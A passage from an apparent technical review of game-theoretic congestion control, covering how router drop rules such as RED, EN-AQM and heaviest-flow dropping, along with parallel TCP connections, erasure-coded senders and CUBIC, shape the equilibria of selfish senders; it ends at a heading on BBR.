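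RED drops more packets as the average queue grows, but that queue contains only the packets RED has let in. In the model used by Dutta and colleagues, total goodput is a fraction L/(1 + L) of capacity when the average queue is L packets, which is 91 per cent at L = 10 and 95 per cent at L = 20. More load makes the queue longer until it reaches the maximum threshold, so total goodput rises and then stays level, even though RED has no equilibrium.

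Shenker's theorems about selfish users don't cover every oblivious rule. Dutta and colleagues proved that none with a limited average queue belongs to the class of service rules Shenker studied.

### Two rules that have an equilibrium

Their first remedy, Virtual Load RED (VLRED), replaces the measured queue with a calculated one. It calculates the average queue v with the formula from Shenker's model, in which the switch never drops a packet:

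v = Λ/(1 − Λ).

VLRED's drop probability rises linearly from 0 when v is at the minimum threshold to 1 at the maximum threshold, M. Dropping packets does not reduce v, so the penalty keeps growing with the load. With M = 24, the router drops every packet once the load reaches 96 per cent of capacity.

Inserting this rule into the equilibrium condition gives

v² + (n + 1)v − nM = 0.

The positive solution is a valid equilibrium for any number of senders if the minimum threshold is below √(1 + M) − 1, which is 4 packets for M = 24. But v approaches M as n grows, and nothing gets through when v equals M.

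For their second rule, Efficient Nash AQM (EN-AQM), they worked backwards. They chose the load they wanted at the equilibrium of n senders, 1 − 1/(4n²), and solved the condition for the drop probability:

p = 1 − √((1 + y)/(3(1 − y))), where y = √(1 − Λ).

A single sender then uses three quarters of the link and loses nothing. The router does not need to know n, because it always uses the same curve and the number of senders determines where on the curve they settle.

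The table compares the two equilibria, with VLRED thresholds of 3 and 24. Goodput is the total for all senders, as a percentage of link capacity.

| Senders | VLRED: packets dropped | VLRED: goodput | EN-AQM: packets dropped | EN-AQM: goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 76% | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 12% | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 38% | 57% | 39% | 61% |
| 50 | 69% | 29% | 42% | 58% |
| 100 | 80% | 19% | 42% | 58% |

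Dutta and colleagues call an equilibrium efficient if total goodput stays above some fixed level and the load stays below another, however many senders there are. EN-AQM meets this definition, but VLRED does not. A rule can meet it and still drop 42 per cent of packets and leave 42 per cent of the link unused. A drop-tail queue would keep the same link almost fully busy, however greedy the senders were. EN-AQM's advantage is that the load at equilibrium never exceeds the link's capacity, so the senders don't flood the links that lead to the bottleneck.

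The losses depend on constants that the designer can change. With a target load of 1 − 1/(100n²), the same method gives a curve on which the equilibrium loss rate never exceeds about 2 per cent. With many senders, however, the queue is about 50 packets long instead of one or two. There is also much less room for error, because all the equilibria now lie between 99 and 100 per cent of capacity. The formula gives no value above 100 per cent, and the router must drop far more packets there. Otherwise, a sender could gain by jumping past the steep part of the curve.

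### The eleventh sender

Even with the original constants, the room for error is small. Under EN-AQM, the equilibrium load is 0.9975 for ten senders and 0.9979 for eleven. For 100 and 101 senders, the loads differ by about one part in two million.

Dutta and colleagues showed that every efficient oblivious rule has this problem if its drop probability rises ever more steeply with the load. At the equilibrium of n senders, the slope of the drop probability is roughly proportional to n. Adding one more sender therefore raises the equilibrium drop probability by roughly n times the gap between the two equilibrium loads. These increases cannot add up to more than 1, so the gaps must shrink faster than 1/n².

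Suppose ten senders are at EN-AQM's equilibrium, each with a rate of just under 0.1, and an eleventh joins at the same rate. The load jumps to about 1.1, beyond the end of the curve, and all eleven have heavy packet losses even though the first ten have not changed their rates. Each sender must slow down by 9 per cent to reach the new equilibrium, but it can't calculate this reduction because it has no information about how many others there are.

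The router would have trouble too, because it has to measure the load. When packets arrive at random, a count of N packets typically has a relative error of 1/√N. To distinguish the equilibrium load of ten senders from that of eleven, a router would have to count more than five million packets. At 100,000 packets per second this takes nearly a minute, and by then some of the senders may have finished.

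Dutta and colleagues concluded that selfish users would find it hard to reach such an equilibrium without help. They suggested looking instead for a "protocol equilibrium", a protocol that uses the network well and that no user gains by abandoning.

### Users who also dislike delay

The senders in that model care only about goodput. *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari, 2011) studies users who want both high throughput T and low delay D. (An M/M/1 queue is a single queue with random arrivals and random service times.) Each user maximises T^a/D, where a larger exponent a gives throughput more weight.

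These users reach an equilibrium even if the router drops nothing, because each suffers from the delay it adds, but they still send too much. With a = 1, ten users choose a total load of 10/11 of capacity, while half of capacity would be best for them as a group. Their combined benefit is a third of what it could be, and this fraction shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of users.

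An obvious fix is for the router to drop every packet when the load exceeds the best total, and none otherwise. Gai and colleagues showed that this rule produces infinitely many equilibria. Any division of the permitted load is stable, even one that gives a single user all of it, because anyone who speeds up makes the router drop every packet.

A drop probability that rises linearly between two loads works better. They proved that suitable values lead to a single equilibrium, which users reach if each repeatedly chooses its best response to the others. The designer can bring the outcome as close to the optimum as they like, but it can never match it. In their example, two users with a = 2 share a link that carries 6 packets per unit of time. Without drops they send 4.8, while the best total is 4. The router starts to drop packets at a load of 4.30 and drops everything at 4.62. The users settle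 at 4.33 and lose a tenth of their packets, so the link carries 3.9.

In this example, the drop probability rises from 0 to 100 per cent while the load rises by only about 7 per cent. Getting closer to the optimum requires a steeper line, which makes errors in the measured load more harmful. Gai and colleagues simulated a router that estimated the load from the previous time slot, and warned that a real system might not get arbitrarily close to the optimum. An oblivious rule can work well for users who dislike delay, but it has the same precision problem as EN-AQM.

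### The window game

Senders may also mind losses for their own sake. Efraimidis, Tsavlidis and Mertzios (2010), in *Window-games between TCP flows*, introduced a simpler game in which each sender picks a window. Chung and Pyrga used a version of it with n senders and a router that can accept C packets per round. As in the model by Kelly and colleagues, a sender's payoff is the number of its packets that get through, minus g for each one it loses. If the windows add up to W, and W is more than C, a drop-tail router picks the W − C packets to drop at random. A sender with window w then expects a payoff of

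(1 + g) × wC/W − gw.

The first term grows more slowly as w rises, because the sender's own packets increase W. The second term grows steadily. Setting the slope to zero and giving all senders the same window leads to the equilibrium

w = (g + 1)C(n − 1)/(g × n²).

This holds if g is at most n − 1. If the penalty for losses is higher than that, the senders don't overfill the queue. Efraimidis and Tsavlidis had shown in an earlier version that this is the only equilibrium in which all windows are equal, and Chung and Pyrga proved that there are no others.

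With C = 100, n = 10 and g = 1, each sender chooses a window of 2 × 100 × 9/100 = 18 packets. The total is 180, so the router drops 80 packets, or 44 per cent. Each sender gets 10 packets through and loses 8, for a payoff of 2. If each sender had sent only 10 packets, each would have had a payoff of 10.

The senders don't stay at 10, because each can gain a lot by being greedy while the others hold back. If nine senders use windows of 10, the tenth does best with a window of about 44. It delivers 33 packets and loses 11, so its payoff is about 22, while each of the others' payoffs falls to about 5.

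The loss rate is the same as in the 2003 model, where senders choose rates instead of windows. Each sender's payoff at the equilibrium is (1 + g)C/n², compared with C/n if everyone shows restraint, so each gets only (1 + g)/n of what it could have had. With g = 1, that is a fifth for ten senders and a fiftieth for 100.

The next table shows what happens to ten senders with C = 100 when losses become cheaper.

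| Loss cost g | Window of each sender | Packets dropped | Payoff of each sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 44% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 909 | 99% | 1.01 |

As g approaches zero, the window grows without bound, and at g = 0 there is no equilibrium unless the game limits window size. This agrees with the drop-tail result of Dutta and colleagues, whose senders lose only the dropped packet. Whether greedy senders reach an equilibrium under drop-tail therefore depends on whether losses carry a further penalty, and the quality of the outcome depends on the size of that penalty.

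The TCP Game loosely fits this pattern: Reno senders correspond to those with a high g, and SACK senders to those with a low g. But the window game penalises every lost packet equally, and Reno does not.

### RED in the window game

Chung and Pyrga also worked out an equilibrium for RED. In their version, the router begins to drop packets when the queue reaches a threshold T, and drops all of them when it reaches C. With T = 50 and the other numbers as before, the formula gives each sender a window of 12.6 packets, for a total of 126 instead of 180.

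This result probably makes RED look better than it is, because it assumes, to keep the formula simple, that the number of packets admitted above the threshold rises linearly with the load. At a load of 126 packets, the linear formula gives a queue of 67, while a more accurate formula in the same paper gives 89. The linear formula therefore overstates the losses at moderate loads and how much RED restrains the senders. With the more accurate formula, the equilibrium load is about 176 packets, almost the same as under drop-tail. With either formula, the senders overfill the queue heavily, as Chung and Pyrga also concluded.

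### Dropping from the heaviest flow

A router that can tell flows apart doesn't need such finely tuned penalties. In *Fair and efficient router congestion control* (2004), Gao, Jain and Schulman looked for rules that would give users a selfish reason to control congestion. They argued that dropping packets indiscriminately can encourage senders to speed up, or let a few insistent senders take most of the router's capacity.

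Under their rule, as Chung and Pyrga adapted it to the window game, the router drops all the excess packets from the flow with the largest window. Other flows lose packets only if the excess is greater than that flow's entire window. The Prince algorithm of Efraimidis and colleagues similarly makes a "scapegoat" of the greediest flow.

Suppose again that ten senders share room for 100 packets, with g = 1. If nine have windows of 10 and the tenth chooses 15, the total is 105. The router drops five packets, all from the tenth sender, which delivers 10 and sees its payoff fall from 10 to 5. Under drop-tail, the same choice would have raised its payoff to 13.6. Choosing a window below 10 does not help either, because the sender would deliver less.

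The drop-tail equilibrium, with ten windows of 18, is no longer stable. One flow loses all 18 of its packets. The router has to drop 62 more, so the other nine flows lose about 7 each. Any sender that reduces its window to 17 avoids being the heaviest, so each has a reason to send slightly less than the others. The only equilibrium is a window of C/n for every flow, which fills the queue exactly and causes no losses.

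The result holds for any g greater than zero, however small, even if g differs between senders. If g is exactly zero, a sender that goes above C/n neither gains nor loses, so it has no reason to hold back.

The rule also does less harm when the number of senders changes. If an eleventh sender joins with a window of 10, the total is 110, and one of the eleven loses all 10 of its packets. The other ten are unaffected, and the link remains fully used. Under EN-AQM, all eleven senders suffered in this situation.

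One weakness is that the losses fall on a single flow at a time. If ten standard TCP senders each overfill a queue by one packet, all ten losses could come from one sender's window, which would force a Reno sender into a timeout. A router that identified the heaviest flow again after every drop would avoid this when the flows are nearly equal, because each drop would make a different flow the heaviest.

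### Senders that learn by trial and error

Senders may not find an equilibrium even if one exists, because they can't see each other's windows and don't know the capacity or how many other senders there are. Gao and colleagues had covered part of this problem. Chung and Pyrga report that Gao's group considered a case where all flows but one send at fixed average rates, and aimed to stop the remaining flow, however aggressive, from doing much better than the best of the others.

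In Chung and Pyrga's model, all senders adjust their windows, and each learns only from its own experience. A sender records its windows and payoffs from the last m rounds. Before each new round, it randomly samples at most half of these rounds and uses the window with the highest average payoff in the sample. Occasionally it makes a mistake and chooses a window at random.

Because of the mistakes, any combination of windows can occur from time to time. A combination is stochastically stable if senders still use it for a positive fraction of the time in the long run, even as mistakes become extremely rare.

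The proof uses a theorem by Jens Josephson and Alexander Matros about players who imitate their own past successes. The theorem concerns better replies, which are changes by one sender that do not lower its payoff. The equilibrium is the only stochastically stable state if a series of better replies leads to it from every combination of windows and no better reply leads away from it.

In a small example of such a series under the heaviest-flow rule, three senders with windows of 8, 3 and 1 share room for 12 packets.

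1. The third sender raises its window from 1 to 4. The total is now 15, but the first sender is the heaviest and loses the three excess packets. The third sender delivers 4 packets instead of 1.
2. The first sender reduces its window from 8 to 5. It delivers as many packets as before and no longer loses any.
3. The second sender raises its window from 3 to 4, and the first sender loses one packet.
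4. The first sender reduces its window from 5 to 4, and all three have equal windows.

The same two kinds of move lead to equal windows from any starting point. Once the windows are equal, any sender that changes its window does worse, as long as g is above zero. So even senders that know nothing about each other end up with equal shares.

Chung and Pyrga proved the corresponding results for drop-tail and RED. In the example above, the same learners end up with windows of 18 and payoffs of 2 under drop-tail. Learning therefore leads to good outcomes only if the router's rule has a good equilibrium.

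The proof gives no upper bound on how long the learning takes. It also assumes the same senders play round after round. On the Internet, flows come and go, and many end before their senders can try more than a few window sizes, so senders might spend much of their time away from the equilibrium.

### When following the protocol is the best choice

Under the heaviest-flow rule, selfish senders find a fair window by themselves. The "protocol equilibrium" that Dutta and colleagues had in mind is instead a fixed protocol that selfish users would choose to keep. In *Incentive compatibility and dynamics of congestion control*, Godfrey, Schapira and colleagues (2010) studied when a protocol can be both efficient (it wastes no capacity) and incentive compatible (each user does best by following it).

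Godfrey and colleagues found that both are possible with routers that use either weighted fair queueing, a form of fair queueing in which some flows may get larger shares than others, or strict priority queueing, which always sends the highest-priority packets first. The senders must use a protocol from a family the researchers call Probing Increase Educated Decrease (PIED). A PIED sender raises its rate to find out how much capacity is available, then uses what it has learned to decide how far to slow down.

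Under fair queueing, a sender's goodput can depend on how much it slows down after a loss. For example, if two flows have equal weights on a link that carries 24 packets per round trip, a sender that tries 14 packets gets 12 through and loses 2. If it then slows down to 12, it keeps its full share and loses nothing, so no other rate would give it a higher goodput. A standard TCP sender would halve its rate to 7 and leave part of its share to the other flow until it recovered, unless it had enough packets queued at the router to make up the difference. Its owner would therefore have a reason to raise β. Fair queueing protects other users from a greedy sender, but it doesn't by itself make standard TCP the best choice.

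Godfrey and colleagues also asked whether a router could achieve both efficiency and incentive compatibility without the separate treatment of each flow that weighted fair queueing requires. Their answer was partly negative, because no router policy that satisfies a condition they call locality can guarantee both.

### More than one congested link

That work also covered how routers affect each other, which the window game leaves out because it has only one router. Suppose flow A crosses link 1 and then link 2, while flow B crosses link 2 and then link 1, and both links are congested. If link 1 lets more of A's packets through, more of them compete with B's packets on link 2. Fewer of B's packets then reach link 1, which leaves more room for A. Godfrey and colleagues found that such feedback can produce complex changes in throughput even when all senders transmit at fixed rates.

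Heavy losses are also more harmful in such networks. Kelly and colleagues analysed greedy senders on a ring of first-in, first-out links, where each flow crosses several congested links. If each flow crosses two links and each link drops half of the packets that reach it, a third of the packets that a link carries are dropped at the next one. Fair queueing eliminates this waste in their ring, because every flow gets the same share on each link and so loses all its excess at the first. This argument depends on the symmetry of the ring.

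The window game results therefore support the heaviest-flow rule on a single bottleneck, but not necessarily on a path with several bottlenecks. A flow may be the heaviest at one router and lose most of its packets at the next, and neither router would take this into account.

### What each router has to record

The rules differ in how much the router has to know and in what they achieve with greedy senders at a single bottleneck.

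| Rule | What the router has to know | Outcome with greedy senders |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-tail | Whether the queue is full | Heavy losses; no equilibrium if losses cost nothing |
| RED | Average queue length | No equilibrium if losses cost nothing |
| VLRED | Total load | An equilibrium, but goodput approaches zero as senders are added |
| EN-AQM | Total load, very precisely | Goodput of at least 58%, but the equilibrium is fragile |
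| Linear rule of Gai and colleagues | Total load, precisely | Close to the best outcome, for users who also dislike delay |
| Heaviest flow, Prince | Which flow has the most packets | Equal shares and no losses, if losses cost anything at all |
| Weighted fair queueing | A queue or record for each flow | Equal or weighted shares; following a PIED protocol is a best response |

The biggest improvement comes when a router can identify the heaviest flow instead of measuring only the total load. An oblivious rule has to penalise every sender for one sender's greed, so the penalty must grow steeper as senders are added. A router that can identify the heaviest flow can penalise the greedy sender for its own excess, without a steep penalty curve or a precise measurement.

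To be certain which flow is the heaviest, a router can keep a count for every flow that has packets in its queue. It can delete a count when the flow's last packet leaves the queue, so a queue of 100 packets never needs more than 100 counts, even if thousands of flows cross the link. All packets can share one first-in, first-out queue, whereas fair queueing also has to sort them. The fair queueing router of Demers and colleagues had already used a similar dropping rule in 1989.

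## Parallel connections and senders without congestion control, 2005 to 2009

The TCP Game left out two ways to take more of a link's capacity: opening several standard connections at once, and replacing TCP with a program that never slows down. The penalty that restrained greedy Reno senders does not work against either.

### The TCP connection game

Download programs such as FlashGet, which fetch a file over several connections at once, prompted *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005). In the game, m users share one bottleneck and always have data to send. Every connection follows standard TCP, and user i chooses only the number of connections, n_i.

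All connections face the same loss rate, so the model gives them the same average window. A connection's rate is its window divided by its round-trip time. If the link has capacity C and user i has a round-trip time of R_i, the user's goodput is

C × (n_i/R_i) / (n_1/R_1 + n_2/R_2 + … + n_m/R_m).

If round-trip times are equal, a user's share of the link equals their share of the connections. If nine users have one connection each and the tenth opens four, the tenth gets 4/13 of the link, or 30.8 per cent.

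This is the same formula as for SACK senders who choose α, with n in place of α, and it leads to the same behaviour. Opening another connection increases a user's goodput whatever other users do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as their software allows. The outcome is also unfair, because if two users both stop at ten connections, the one with half the round-trip time gets twice the goodput.

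In the model the link is always full, so total goodput can't show any harm. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the total rate at which users must transmit to keep the link full, which is C/(1 − p) at a loss rate of p. This cost is lowest when every user has one connection. If p_opt is the loss rate in that case and p_NE is the loss rate at the equilibrium, the price of anarchy is

(1 − p_opt)/(1 − p_NE).

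As the number of connections grows, each one gets a smaller share of the link. TCP slows a connection down only in response to losses, so the loss rate has to rise. It approaches 100 per cent as the number of connections grows without limit, which makes the price of anarchy unbounded.

The table solves their equations for two users on a link of 1,250 packets per second with a round-trip time of 0.24 seconds.

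| Connections per user | Packets lost | Packets sent per 100 delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 100 |
| 100 | 8% | 109 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 135 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 199 |

The price of anarchy is unbounded, but on this link it rises slowly. Two users would need 10,000 connections each to double the traffic. But the effect depends on the total number of connections, so 200 users with ten connections each would also lose 26 per cent of their packets, compared with 8 per cent if each had one.

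These figures come from a loss formula that includes timeouts. It predicted the loss rate well in Zhang and colleagues' packet-level simulations of up to about 1,000 connections on a link of 10 megabits per second. The simpler formula, in which the window is proportional to 1/√p, was useless for large numbers of connections, because most of them then have windows of a packet or two and spend much of their time waiting for timers to expire.

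### Why Reno does not prevent this

Zhang and colleagues contrasted their result with the reasonably efficient equilibrium that Akella and colleagues had found for Reno with drop-tail queues. The two results are compatible because the players in each game have different choices.

In the earlier example with ten flows, a Reno sender with α = 4 got only 4 per cent of the link because it lost about four packets from one window and timed out. Four standard connections also send about four packets too many, but these come from four different windows. Reno can repair each loss without a timeout, so the user gets roughly the 30.8 per cent the formula predicts. If an overflow does make one connection time out, the other three keep sending.

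Parallel connections are also a better strategy than a large α when losses fall independently, as under RED. With four connections, a lost packet halves only one window, so the user loses an eighth of its total window instead of half. Against nine standard flows, a user with α = 4 gets an 18 per cent share in this case, while one with four connections again gets 31 per cent.

So the reassuring Reno result holds only while each user has one connection.

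### When sending has a price

In a second version of the game, users subtract a cost from their goodput for every packet they send. The cost may be their own, or it may represent concern for the network. If k is the cost of sending a packet relative to the value of delivering one (the original paper uses β, which has nothing to do with the AIMD parameter), a user who transmits at rate x has a payoff of

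x(1 − p) − kx = x(1 − p − k).

The payoff becomes negative once the loss rate exceeds 1 − k, so users stop opening connections before that point. This limits the price of anarchy to less than (1 − p_opt)/k, where p_opt is the loss rate of two users with one connection each. When there are so many users that one connection each causes heavy losses, nobody opens a second, and the equilibrium is the same as the optimum.

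Users can open many connections even when the loss of efficiency is bounded. With k = 0.7 and the link from the table, Zhang and colleagues found an equilibrium in which each of the two users opens about 661 connections. The loss rate is then about 22 per cent, and the price of anarchy is 1.29, against an upper bound of 1.43.

In the model by Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, two senders with equivalent penalties would lose no packets. A penalty of 0.7 for every packet sent has the same effect on choices as a penalty of g = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for every packet lost, and two senders overload the link in that model only if g is below 1. But those senders choose their rates directly. In the connection game, opening another connection raises the loss rate, and the other user's TCP connections slow down in response. A greedy user therefore gains more against rivals who follow the rules of TCP than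 against rivals with fixed rates.

As a side effect, the sending cost equalises goodput at the equilibrium between users with different round-trip times. Users open connections in proportion to their round-trip times, so a user with a round trip of 0.2 seconds opens twice as many as one with 0.1 seconds. TCP normally gives higher goodput to the user with the shorter round trip.

A third version penalises users for the resources each open connection uses, such as memory and processor time. Users then open fewer connections and lose fewer packets, although the upper bound stays the same. If the penalties differ between users, the user with the more powerful computer opens more connections and gets more of the link.

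Zhang and colleagues tested the version with only a sending cost in a simulation with two users, a RED queue and k = 0.8. They measured each user's best response to the other, and the two responses met very close to the predicted point. They also proved that two users who take turns responding return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance.

They suggested that such costs may partly explain why using multiple connections had not caused congestion collapse. This is plausible, but the result depends heavily on k, for which they had no measurements. With k = 0.05, the bound allows a price of anarchy of about 20.

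### Duplicates and digital fountains

A user who abandons congestion control altogether no longer needs extra connections. The resulting damage to goodput on a single link depends mainly on whether the packets that get through are useful.

*A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons* (López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues, 2005) models N senders on a link that carries one packet per time slot and has a queue of m packets. A cooperative sender transmits once every N slots. A fully greedy sender transmits in every slot, repeating the same packet until the receiver has it.

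If all N senders are greedy, each has a 1/N chance per slot of getting a packet into the queue, which takes N slots on average. The packet then takes m slots to get through the queue, during which the sender fills any other places it gets with duplicates. It delivers one useful packet every N + m slots instead of every N. With 25 senders and a queue of 20, the link is always busy but delivers only 25/45, or 56 per cent, of what it could. A longer queue makes this worse because it holds more duplicates. A sender that cooperated alone would do worse, delivering just one packet every 625 slots.

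In a simpler version of the model that left out duplicates, the harm disappeared, and each fully greedy sender got 1/N of the link, as under cooperation. López and colleagues called this conclusion "somehow unnatural" and attributed it to the missing duplicates. Two years later, they analysed a kind of protocol for which the same conclusion is nearly correct.

The protocol relies on erasure coding, which adds redundant packets so that the receiver can reconstruct the data even when some packets are lost. For example, a sender with two packets, A and B, might also transmit a third that combines them bit by bit, and the receiver could recover A and B from any two of the three. A digital fountain code can turn k packets into a practically unlimited stream of different encoded packets. The receiver can recover the original data from any (1 + ε)k of them, with ε typically between 0.02 and 0.05.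 The sender transmits encoded packets at a constant rate until it gets a stop message, without needing to find out which ones the network dropped.

López and colleagues simulated 25 senders on a link of 100 kilobits per second with a drop-tail queue. Each could use TCP or a fountain protocol without congestion control. A TCP sender always gained by switching, so in equilibrium all of them used the fountain protocol. Their goodput was slightly higher than if all had used TCP, because TCP had not quite filled the link. With a coding overhead of 10 per cent, their goodput was slightly lower than with TCP. In a game with only fountain senders, each did best by transmitting as fast as possible.

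If all 25 senders transmit at the full speed of the link, the router drops 96 per cent of their packets. López and colleagues did not regard this as a tragedy, because goodput hardly changes. By the standard of the connection game it would be a terrible equilibrium, since the senders transmit 25 packets for every one delivered. Which view is right depends on whether the lost packets use capacity that other traffic needs before the router drops them. In this model they do not, because each sender has its own line to the bottleneck.

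### The law of the jungle

*Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (Bonald, Feuillet and Proutière, 2009) models a larger network, where many flows share the links that lead to a bottleneck. All sources transmit at their maximum rates and recover from losses with ideal erasure coding. Transfers start at random times and end when the receiver has the whole document.

If documents arrive faster than the network can deliver them, the number of unfinished transfers grows without limit. Bonald and colleagues defined efficiency in terms of the highest load the network can sustain without this happening. They found that efficiency stays above 90 per cent for most network layouts, provided the sources' maximum rates are one or two orders of magnitude below link capacity.

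The reason is that the combined traffic of many slow sources fluctuates little. Suppose that documents arriving at a link would fill 90 per cent of its capacity on average. If the extra time caused by losses is ignored, the number of active transfers follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these figures:

| Source rate, as a fraction of link capacity | Average number of active transfers | Packets dropped |
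|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 9% |
| 1/100 | 90 | 0.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 900 | under 0.001% |

When sources are slow, the link rarely drops packets, so few packets use capacity on one link only to be dropped at the next. Congestion control adds little on such a network because the sources' own connections already limit their rates. Feuillet (2010), in *On the flow-level stability of data networks without congestion control*, proved the limiting case for two kinds of network, a row of links and a tree whose branches merge towards the root. As source rates approach zero, the load these networks can sustain approaches the maximum.

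Bonald and colleagues concluded that there is generally no congestion collapse. It can still happen in principle where routes overlap in a closed loop, as a ring of links, each with a capacity of 1, illustrates. Every flow crosses two links in a row. Each link receives new traffic from sources at a rate f, and also traffic at a rate y that has already crossed the previous link. When the link is overloaded, it drops packets at random, so both kinds of traffic lose the same fraction. This gives

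y = f/(f + y),

and each link delivers y/(f + y) to its final destinations. The most it could deliver is 0.5, because every packet uses two links. At f = 1 it delivers 0.38, at f = 2 it delivers 0.27, and at f = 10 only 0.08. New packets crowd out packets that have already used half of their route.

Suppose that documents arrive at a rate of 0.3 per link. The ring can normally handle this load, but if a random surge of transfers raises f above about 1.6, it delivers less than 0.3. Unfinished transfers then accumulate and raise f further, which reduces deliveries again, and the ring cannot recover. This is the collapse from undelivered packets that worried Floyd and Fall, except that here it sustains itself. Slow sources make the initial surge rarer but do not rule it out.

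Fair dropping prevents this loss of efficiency. Every flow then loses all its excess on its first link, as with fair queueing in the ring that Kelly and colleagues studied, so the ring delivers its maximum however large f becomes. Bonald and colleagues found that a simple fair drop policy is enough for full efficiency.

### Decongestion control

Raghavan and Snoeren (2006), in *Decongestion Control*, had already proposed building a network this way. Senders would transmit as fast as possible, routers would drop packets fairly, and erasure coding would make up for the losses. In their protocol design, Achoo, the sender divides its data into batches and transmits encoded packets from one batch until the receiver confirms that it has decoded all of it. The receiver also reports how fast packets are arriving.

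They argued that such a network would leave greedy users little to exploit, because everybody sends at full speed and a flow that exceeds its fair share loses the excess. A sender can still adjust how much redundancy its packets contain, but this doesn't affect anyone else. Fair dropping is essential when paths cross several bottlenecks. Without it, a flow that crosses three links with a loss rate of 50 per cent each would deliver only an eighth of its packets, while a flow that crosses one of them would deliver half.

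A sender with several transfers may even have a selfish reason to waste less. In an example by Raghavan and Snoeren, computers A and B can each send 10 megabits per second to a router. Both send to C over a link that carries 14, so each gets 7. A then starts a second transfer to D, whose link carries only 2, and splits its capacity equally between the two transfers. It now sends 5 to D, of which 3 are lost, and 5 to C, where B gets the remaining 9. Trial and error shows that A can send less to D without reducing what D receives. A shifts the spare capacity to C until C again receives 7 from it. If A were sending only to D, it would have no such reason to slow down.

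Raghavan and Snoeren knew that packets dropped late in their path could waste capacity, but they guessed that most losses would occur near the senders. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren tested this guess with simulations in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*. Among the packets dropped after the first router, they called those that also displaced useful traffic "zombies".

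For example, two flows each send 20 units of traffic towards a shared link with a capacity of 20. The router gives each of them 10. One flow's final link carries only 2, so the next router drops 8 of its 10 units. Those 8 are zombies because the other flow could have used their share of the link to deliver 8 more units of its own. The network therefore delivers 12 units instead of 20. If the other flow's final link had carried only 5, the same 8 units would not have reduced the total delivered.

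McCullough and colleagues simulated two real backbones, the European research network GEANT2 and a 2006 map of the commercial network Level 3, with far more demand than either could carry. The table shows total goodput in gigabits per second.

| Senders' behaviour | GEANT2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No excess packets (ideal fair shares) | 192 | 266 |
| At most 20% faster than current goodput | 186 | 263 |
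| As fast as possible | 162 | 228 |

Sending at full speed reduced goodput by about 15 per cent. On GEANT2, about 1,675 gigabits per second of traffic passed the first router and was dropped later, but only 31 gigabits per second of it displaced useful traffic. A modest limit on excess sending prevented most of the damage. However, each sender in these simulations had a single flow, so it gained nothing by respecting the limit. It also lost nothing, so the limit is a reasonable default for software, but the full-speed figures are a safer guide to what selfish senders would do.

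McCullough and colleagues noted that fair dropping did not always achieve the full efficiency that Bonald and colleagues had found. The results differ at least partly because McCullough's group calculated the goodput of a fixed set of flows that never end, whereas in Bonald's model transfers accumulate on a route that gets too little capacity. Under fair dropping, a route with more flows receives a larger share. If 18 transfers on the first route in the example compete with 2 on the second, the first route gets 18 of the 20 units. The network can therefore sustain a load that it would not deliver with one permanent flow on each route.

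In the mailing-list message *Congestion control as a hot topic in IETF*, Emmanuel Lochin (2013) later described preliminary simulations of a similar protocol alongside Achoo on a network modelled on an Internet provider's. He thought the results tended to confirm that such an architecture was sustainable, but the message included no figures.

### How much rests on the coding

All the favourable results for senders without congestion control assume that almost every packet that arrives is useful. The overhead of the codes is a small problem, because an overhead of 5 per cent reduces goodput by about 5 per cent. Raghavan and Snoeren expected some codes to have no overhead on medium-sized batches, although these would require more computation.

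The stop message matters more. It takes time to reach the sender, and everything that arrives in the meantime is useless. For a file of size D, López and colleagues put the useful fraction of the traffic at

D/(D + rate × round-trip time).

If the sender transmits 1 megabyte per round trip, 99 per cent of the traffic is useful for a 100-megabyte file, but only 9 per cent is useful for a 100-kilobyte web page. López and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to large transfers, such as video files. The model by Bonald and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes ideal coding.

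Coding also can't help with a message that fits in one packet. At a loss rate of 96 per cent, a computer would have to send 17 copies of its reply to a connection request for an even chance that at least one arrives. Raghavan and Snoeren proposed sending duplicates of such messages, but saw that attackers could exploit this by tricking other computers into sending large numbers of replies. They suggested that a receiver speed up its replies only as much as the sender speeds up its requests.

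The case for a network of fountain senders is most convincing for long downloads, which are also the transfers where opening many TCP connections is worthwhile. On a single bottleneck, either strategy can keep the link full of useful data while the loss rate climbs. A penalty for sending restrains users in the connection game, but the fountain models do not penalise senders for lost packets. In networks with several links, the favourable results require either sources much slower than the links or routers that drop packets fairly. Neither condition holds when a server's own connection is as fast as the network's links and the routers use ordinary drop-tail queues.

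## Choosing between CUBIC and BBR, 2016 to 2026

In the TCP Game, each sender tuned α and β. Today the important players are website operators, who usually choose a whole algorithm. Since 2016 they have mostly chosen between CUBIC, which slows down when it loses packets, and BBR (Bottleneck Bandwidth and Round-trip propagation time), a Google algorithm that calculates its sending rate from measurements of the path. Dropbox, Spotify and YouTube all cited higher throughput as a reason for adopting BBR.

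CUBIC had largely replaced NewReno. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) attributed this partly to CUBIC's aggressiveness. It took bandwidth from flows using older algorithms, so operators who cared about throughput had little option but to switch. Mishra et al. concluded that BBR probably would not replace CUBIC in the same way.

### How CUBIC grows its window

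After a loss, CUBIC multiplies its window by 0.7, where standard TCP would halve it. If W_max was the window at the time of the loss, the window t seconds later is

W(t) = W_max + 0.4 × (t − K)³, where K = ∛(0.75 × W_max).

With W_max = 100 packets, K is 4.2 seconds. The window drops to 70, climbs to 96 within two seconds and flattens near 100, where the last loss happened. If no new loss occurs, it then grows faster again and reaches 122 eight seconds after the drop.

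This growth depends on elapsed time, not on the number of round trips. A standard TCP sender that halves a window of 100 needs 50 round trips to regain it, or 5 seconds if each round trip takes 0.1 seconds and 10 seconds if each takes 0.2. CUBIC takes 4.2 seconds in both cases. Like Reno, it keeps filling a drop-tail queue until the queue overflows.

### How BBR sets its rate

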